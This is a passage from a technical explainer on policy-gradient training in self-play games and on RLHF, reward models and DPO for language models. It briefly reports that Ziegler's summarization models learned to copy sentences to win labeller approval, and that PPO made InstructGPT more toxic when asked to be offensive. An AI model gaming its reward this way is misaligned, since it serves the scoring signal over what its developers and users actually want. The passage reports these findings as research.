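The natural policy gradient is the easiest version to follow here, since it just adds the payoff of each action, times a step size $\eta$, to the action's logit. With infinitely small steps, the policy passes through all three rows and returns exactly to the first. With steps of any real size, it spirals outwards. To see why, write $q(a)$ for the payoff of action $a$. One step gives

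$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{\eta q(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p(b)\, e^{\eta q(b)}.$$

The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the exponentials cancel when we multiply the three new probabilities together, and the new product is the old product divided by $Z^3$. $Z$ is greater than 1, because the average payoff against a copy is zero and the exponential function curves upwards, so the product shrinks at every step. The product is largest when the probabilities are equal, so the policy moves further from equal probabilities as the product shrinks.

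All of this uses the exact gradient, so a better baseline, a critic or a larger batch would only make the policy follow the spiral more closely.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

If the policy plays each action a third of the time, every action earns zero and the gradient vanishes. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measure the distance from it by *exploitability*. For a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the first player's expected reward, it is

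$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

A policy's exploitability is what an opponent would earn by playing the *best response* to it, the policy that does best against it, and taking each side half the time. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the policy in the first row of the table has 0.25, and the equilibrium has 0. Exploitability varies between 0.13 and 0.27 around the circle.

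In Go, both players see the whole board, so in principle a best move stays best even if the opponent expects it. When players hide information or move at the same time, the value of an action can depend on how often the policy takes it. For example, a bluff in poker works only if the player bluffs rarely enough for others to fold. According to Rudolph and colleagues, ordinary policy gradients generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

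### Training against the past

One remedy is to keep old versions as opponents, as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five did. In *fictitious self-play*, each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock adds paper, then eventually scissors, then rock again, and the shares of the three approach a third each. The mixture approaches the equilibrium, but each policy in it plays a single action and has an exploitability of 1.

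Fictitious play is also slow. Rudolph and colleagues ran an exact version on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Its exploitability was still 0.10 after 512 rounds. The exploitability reached 0.0004 with a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which adjusts the action probabilities in each situation according to how much better other actions would have done. In a large game, each round of fictitious play also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

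Vinyals and colleagues found another cost while training AlphaStar: many games go to waste on old opponents that the policy beats almost every time. They therefore picked opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - \mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^k,$$

where a larger $k$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With $k = 2$, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

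### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's opponents came from a *league* of almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies of agents from earlier in training. Twelve agents were learning at any time, four for each of StarCraft's races.

Only the *main agents*, one per race, later played people. They spent 35% of their training games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league, with harder opponents chosen more often. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. *Main exploiters* trained only against the main agents, to find weaknesses that the main agents then had to fix. *League exploiters*, two per race, trained against all past players, to find strategies that no player in the league could counter. Exploiters did not have to play well in general, and DeepMind often reset them to the imitation-trained policy so that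 they would find something new.

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents, without exploiters, in the simplified setting they used for their other tests. They measured strength by Elo rating against a set of test agents, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against hardest past version |
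|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69–71% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 69–71% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 69–71% |

The agent trained by pure self-play was only 21 Elo points weaker than the one trained on the mixture, but on average some past version of it won more than half their games. Training only against past versions prevented this, but the resulting agents were 267 to 397 points weaker than the mixture. An Elo rating against a fixed set of opponents would have hidden most of the problem with self-play.

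Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A score for how hard the whole league is to exploit rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. In the full 44-day run, the least exploitable mixture of the league's players gave little weight to old players, which suggests that the league as a whole was not cycling through the same strategies.

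### Damping the circle

A different remedy changes the update and leaves the opponent alone. *Magnetic mirror descent*, a policy-gradient method from 2023, chooses the next policy by maximising

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_t).$$

The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, $\pi_t$. The middle term pulls it towards a fixed policy $\rho$, called the "magnet". If the magnet chooses actions uniformly at random, the solution is to add $\eta q(a)$ to each logit, as before, and then divide all the logits by $1 + \alpha\eta$.

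In rock-paper-scissors, that division pulls the policy inwards while the payoffs push it round. Close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/3}}{1 + \alpha\eta}.$$

Without the magnet, $\alpha$ is zero and the factor is always above 1. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.997, and the distance halves about every 210 steps. With the same $\alpha$ and a step size of 1, the factor is 1.10 and the policy spirals outwards again. The policy converges only if the step size is small enough for the strength of the pull.

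The pull also moves play away from the best policy when that policy is not uniform. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a move worth 0.1 less than the best one still gets 14% of the best move's probability. A trainer can reduce $\alpha$ over time, but then has to reduce the step size too. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that, with a fixed penalty, a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

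### Do games with hidden information need special methods?

Much like magnetic mirror descent, PPO with an entropy bonus maximises reward, encourages varied actions and limits the size of each update. Yet researchers had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline for methods built on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had performed poorly because it was badly tuned, and ran the largest comparison so far to test this.

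The experiments used five games: liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, few enough to compute exploitability exactly. The experiments compared three policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four other methods: NFSP, which builds on fictitious play; PSRO, which trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of earlier ones; ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimisation; and R-NaD, the regularised method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program. Every method got 50 random hyperparameter settings per game, with three runs for each setting. The best five settings then got ten fresh runs each, for 7,000 runs in all.

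None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes did as well as the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well.

The entropy bonus mattered a lot. The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, well above the defaults of 0 to 0.01 in seven popular software libraries. Someone who ran PPO with those defaults would have concluded that it does not work in these games.

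Rudolph and colleagues do not consider the question settled, because four of the five games are similar and they tested only one version of each specialised approach. The set-up may also have favoured policy gradients. The entropy coefficients for policy gradients started from a value already known to work in such games, whereas the other methods mostly started from library defaults. Every run also stopped at 10 million steps, which disadvantages methods that must solve a new learning problem in each round.

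The winning methods were also far from perfect play. In a check of the study's code, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.14 on phantom tic-tac-toe, compared with 0.0004 for the exact method, which covers every situation in the game. The study shows only that policy gradients beat the neural-network versions of game-theoretic methods. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Sokota, one of the study's authors, attributes the long neglect of policy gradients partly to the lack of software for measuring exploitability in games of this size.

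### Stratego

Stratego is far too large for exact methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a Stratego program, Ataraxos, by self-play, without human games or a league. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, although Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

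Sokota and colleagues started training Ataraxos with large updates and a strong penalty for straying from random play, then reduced both as training continued. When they weakened the penalty too fast, the policy improved quickly at first, then lost its variety, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the policy stayed underdeveloped.

Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions. It then makes one more regularised update to its policy, for the current position only. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty for leaving the trained policy, search instead lowered the rating to 1,733.

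The trained policy was also strong without search. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side, it won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. The closest series, against Niemeijer, ended with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

Like Ataraxos, DeepNash learned by regularised self-play. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many training games and a five-hundredth of the computing cost. Both systems simply trained against themselves, but the way the policy learned from each game made a very large difference, although search also helped Ataraxos.

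A program can also rely more on search. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) credit advances in search for the success of Obscuro, the first superhuman program for fog-of-war chess, in which players see only part of the board.

### The update or the opponents?

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe training in such games as two loops. The inner loop improves a policy against given opponents, and the outer loop chooses the opponents. They removed the outer loop for Generals.io, where two players expand armies across a partly hidden map. Their agent used PPO with an entropy bonus, trained only against its current policy, and received a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it topped all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play, and it beat the two strongest human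 players 189–67 and 32–18.

For public play, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early stages of training, the averaged network was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version. They suggest that it retains some skill against opponents that the latest policy no longer meets, which would let it replace a pool of old players while using fewer resources. They also changed the gradient estimate to train only on the actions with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. This put agents 150 to 250 points ahead after 24 hours, mainly because each update took less time.

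So the choice of opponents explains almost none of the success in Stratego and Generals.io. But a more accurate gradient estimate can't explain all the rest, because even following the exact gradient leads to cycles without a penalty or a suitable mix of opponents.

In StarCraft, the choice of training opponents mattered about as much as the choice of gradient estimator. Adding the exploiters gained 284 Elo points, while the uncorrected critic and UPGO together added very roughly 270, judging by win rates against fixed opponents. The two tests used different opponents, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared.

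It is unclear whether better regularisation could have replaced the league. AlphaStar had a KL penalty that pulled it towards human play, yet agents trained by pure self-play still forgot how to beat their old versions. That penalty may have been too weak or badly scheduled, or StarCraft may have more strategies to forget. Straka and colleagues did not train a league for comparison, and nobody has yet tried the Stratego method on StarCraft.

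## How do policy gradients train a language model on human feedback?

A language model trained on human feedback usually has no opponent. It writes a response, and a network called the reward model scores it. The same response gets the same score until someone retrains the reward model, so the cycles that occur in self-play don't arise. Unlike the winner of a Go game, the quality of a summary isn't determined by rules, so trainers first have to learn the reward from people's judgements.

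OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, set the pattern for RLHF. OpenAI trained a model to imitate answers people had written, fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, and then used PPO to raise the scores the reward model gave to the first model's responses. According to Lambert, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT described the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

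### From video clips to text

The method began with games and robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano et al. (2017) trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward. Learning a standard task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

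The contractors kept comparing new clips during training, so the reward kept changing. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because these had already worked with changing rewards. They used TRPO for the robots and a simpler actor-critic method for Atari.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a story. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model's continuations were preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid text.

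Summarization was harder, and models trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy whole sentences. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labellers still preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The policy had learned to produce what labellers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for it as a shortcut.

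Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained their labellers more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that only imitated human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Longer summaries account for some, but not most, of the gain. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced this work with the Pythia family of models.

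### InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website, and labellers wrote the rest.

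| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompts |

About 40 contractors labelled the data, after a test of how well they recognised sensitive content and agreed with the researchers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Usually only one person ranked the responses to a prompt. When two people compared the same responses, they agreed about 73% of the time. The labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

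Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the written answers, much as AlphaGo's first stage raised the probability of human moves. The later stages then start from a model that answers questions instead of just continuing the text.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model starts as a language model. The trainer replaces the output layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that gives a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. All the InstructGPT policies used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

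People are better at comparing responses than at giving consistent numerical scores, so the reward model has to infer scores from comparisons. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

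Christiano and colleagues compare the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split, and if the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. For a ranking of $K$ responses, the loss averages over all the pairs:

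$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose two responses have scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If the labeller prefers the first, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient 2.7 times as large.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single example prevented the overfitting and let the model process each response only once.

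Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scores' overall level. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers written by labellers had an average score of zero. A constant shift does not affect the expected policy gradient, for the same reason that a constant baseline does not.

To test whether the reward model had learned only one group's preferences, researchers split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. Both rates are close to the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

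### PPO with a penalty at each token

In the last stage, the policy writes a response to each prompt, and the trainer uses PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log h(x,y)\big].$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. On average, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from human play had a similar role.

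The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. With $h_t$ for the same ratio for the single token $y_t$, given the prompt and the text before it, the reward for that token is

$$r_t = -\beta \log h_t + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token,} \\ 0 & \text{at all others.} \end{cases}$$

If the policy has doubled the probability of a token, choosing that token lowers the reward by $\beta \log 2$, or 0.014 with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02. A hundred such tokens lower it by 1.4, which is more than the difference in reward between two responses when people prefer one of them 73% of the time.

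The critic, GAE and clipping work with these rewards as they do in games. InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model, so it could already score text. Stiennon and colleagues had also kept the critic's parameters separate from the policy's, because the critic's updates could otherwise damage the language model early in training.

The policy generated 256,000 responses in this stage, a fifth of the number of games in AlphaGo's REINFORCE stage. PPO trained the policy on them in 500 batches of 512, making one pass through each. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the stage took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

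A variant called PPO-ptx adds a second gradient at every step, which trains the policy to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues introduced it because PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests. "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained with this variant.

### How text differs from a game

As in the earlier comparison with Go, the state is the prompt and the text so far, each token is an action, and a complete response is an episode. The final reward now comes from the reward model.

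The starting policy matters more for text than for Go. AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play because every game has a winner, even when both sides play badly. A language model choosing tokens at random would almost never write a sensible sentence, so the reward model would have nothing useful to compare. RLHF instead starts from a policy that already writes fluently and often gives a good answer.

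The reward is also less reliable than in Go, where the rules determine who won, however strange the moves were. The reward model has learned from particular kinds of responses and can be wrong about others, so its score becomes less reliable as training moves the policy further from the responses that people compared. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for the KL penalty. The other is that the penalty encourages varied responses.

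### Is an action a token or a whole response?

The comparison with Go treats each token as an action, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The alternative is to treat the whole response as a single action, so every episode has one step. Researchers call a one-step problem a *bandit*, after the slot machine. Lambert presents RLHF this way because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the previous response.

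For REINFORCE, the two views give the same update, because the score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens. They differ once the trainer adds a critic or clipping. A token-level critic can give each token its own advantage, whereas in a bandit the whole response has only one. Clipping can also affect single tokens and whole responses differently. If an update makes each token of a 100-token response 1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.01, inside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, far outside that range.

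Ouyang and colleagues describe their task as a bandit problem, in which the policy responds to a prompt and the episode ends. But they apply a KL penalty at each token and estimate advantages with GAE, so in training they treat each token as an action.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

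Because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$F(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum $Z$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

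Substituting this gives

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues noted.

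Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.5 \times e^2 = 3.69$ and $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.5$, and dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence from the reference | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
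| 0.88, the optimum | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Always giving the better response would increase the reward, but it would increase the penalty by more. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is 0.72 for both responses. The better one gets a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.28 for having become more likely, and the worse one gets a reward of 0, plus 0.72 for having become less likely. With the mean as a baseline, both advantages are zero, so the gradient is zero.

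The weight $\beta$ determines how strongly the policy responds to small differences in reward. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer one response to the other 73% of the time, a policy with $\beta = 1$ would learn to give the preferred response 73% of the time in this example. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would do so 88% of the time. With InstructGPT's value of 0.02, the odds would be $e^{50}$ to 1, and the policy would almost never give the other response.

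In practice, training stops before the policy reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the optimum after 2 million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of it. InstructGPT's policy generated only an eighth as many responses, so the short training run, as well as the penalty, probably limited how far it moved. The penalty still mattered, as labellers rated the responses highest when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

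### What did the PPO stage add?

Labellers preferred responses from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

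These results measure the whole pipeline, including the training on written answers. The best evidence on the PPO stage is the comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time.

Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of PPO. The supervised model made 16 passes through the written answers, whereas PPO started from a model that had made two passes and also trained on some pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting points and found that the choice made little difference. The 73.4% also reflects both PPO and the 33,000 rankings used to train the reward model, so it does not show whether a simpler method could have used those rankings equally well.

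Automatic tests of the 175-billion-parameter models show further effects of each stage. The TruthfulQA prompts included six sample questions with answers, while the last four tests were zero-shot, meaning their prompts had no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
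| Toxicity when asked to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

Almost all of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, came with PPO. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but many of the additional true answers were uninformative. The gain depends on the prompt and the size of the model. With a prompt to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the model gave true and informative answers 26% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 38% after PPO. The smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size.

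The reduction in toxic text came from supervised fine-tuning, not PPO. When the prompt asked for offensive text, PPO made the output considerably more toxic. This is consistent with the labellers' instructions to put helpfulness first, since a policy trained to do what users ask will also follow harmful requests.

PPO also caused most of the losses in reading comprehension on SQuADv2 and in translation. Most of the loss on DROP had already happened during supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Adding pretraining gradients recovered most of the SQuADv2 and translation losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

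A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. With the smallest model, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, even when $\beta$ was raised to 2, a hundred times its usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures changes in the responses to the training prompts, which seldom resemble these tests, while pretraining text covers a much wider range.

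### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Lambert notes that developers have not released full training details for the most complex models. The published reports describe many more stages than InstructGPT had. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used problems whose answers a program could check. Only the final stage used reward models for human preferences, along with more of those problems.

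By 2026, several developers were training specialist models and then combining them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. A single model then learned from all the specialists through *on-policy distillation*. It writes its own responses and is trained to reduce the KL divergence between its token probabilities and a specialist's. This is InstructGPT's penalised objective with the reward set to zero and the specialist as the reference model, so the optimal policy matches the specialist exactly.

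NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry reward model with a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores and ranks them. The report cites studies in which such models performed better on new kinds of text. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching known scores and rankings. The training data included the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, votes by users of a public website that compares chatbots, and synthetic safety examples.

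A judge that compares two responses does not directly give each one a reward, and NVIDIA has tried several ways to derive one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every response to a prompt with every other, or 120 comparisons for 16 responses, then adjusts the rewards to favour shorter answers of good quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", trained mainly with RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. A judge compares each of the teacher's responses with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4, and its scores on separate criteria are averaged. Comparing a policy's responses with one another raises the standard as the policy improves, as in self-play, whereas a fixed answer keeps the standard the same throughout training.

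## Can human preferences be learned without a policy gradient?

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns human preferences without a policy gradient. It trains a language model directly on human comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, and needs no reward model, critic or sampling during training (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). In the paper's tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarization and dialogue. Most later comparisons favour methods that keep sampling from the current policy. But some of those methods also use DPO's loss, and their results suggest that the fresh samples matter more than the policy-gradient formula.

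### Turning the policy into its own reward model

RLHF goes from a reward $r$ to the best policy under the KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues use this formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy is the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

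Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains, written for the policy in training, is its *implicit reward*, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting the difference between two implicit rewards into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

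$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss needs only the log-probabilities of two given responses under the policy and the reference model, so backpropagation works from end to end.

In the earlier example, two equally likely responses had rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ was 0.5. With these rewards, people choose the better response 73% of the time. The average DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1, which happens when the policy gives the better response 88% of the time. This policy also maximises the penalised reward.

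### DPO's gradient and REINFORCE's

For one pair, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight in front is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and close to zero when they already strongly favour the preferred response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

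REINFORCE combines the same two scores. Suppose that it samples responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and uses their average reward as the baseline. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between their rewards and $\Delta \hat r$ the difference between their implicit rewards. The KL penalty on a response is exactly its implicit reward, so the two updates are

$$\text{REINFORCE:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big],$$

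$$\text{DPO, on average:}\quad \beta\big(\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r)\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big].$$

The DPO average is over labellers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. For any pair, the two updates point in the same direction, and both are zero when $\Delta \hat r = \Delta r$. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no clipping, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of the same pairwise differences that appear in DPO's gradient.

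The methods still differ in where their responses come from. REINFORCE needs responses sampled from the current policy to estimate the gradient of expected reward. DPO follows the gradient of a classification loss on a fixed set of response pairs, which can come from any source, and lowering that loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

### When do both methods have the same optimum?

The derivation of DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also optimizes over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), DPO has a unique optimum if the reference model and the process that chooses the pairs both give every response some probability, but no real dataset comes close to comparing every response.

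Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same optima even without such coverage, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the policy class contains the optimum, and the trainer solves every stage exactly. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that when the networks cannot express the true reward or the best policy, RLHF, ordinary DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on which network is too limited. They also construct a case with a sparse reward in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

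### How an unseen response can gain probability

Suppose labellers compare a medium-length answer, A, with a short one, B, and 73% prefer A. The policy could also write C, a long, rambling answer that nobody has compared with another. The toy policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which adds nothing to the logit of B, $\theta$ to the logit of A and $2\theta$ to the logit of C. With $\beta = 0.5$, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$.

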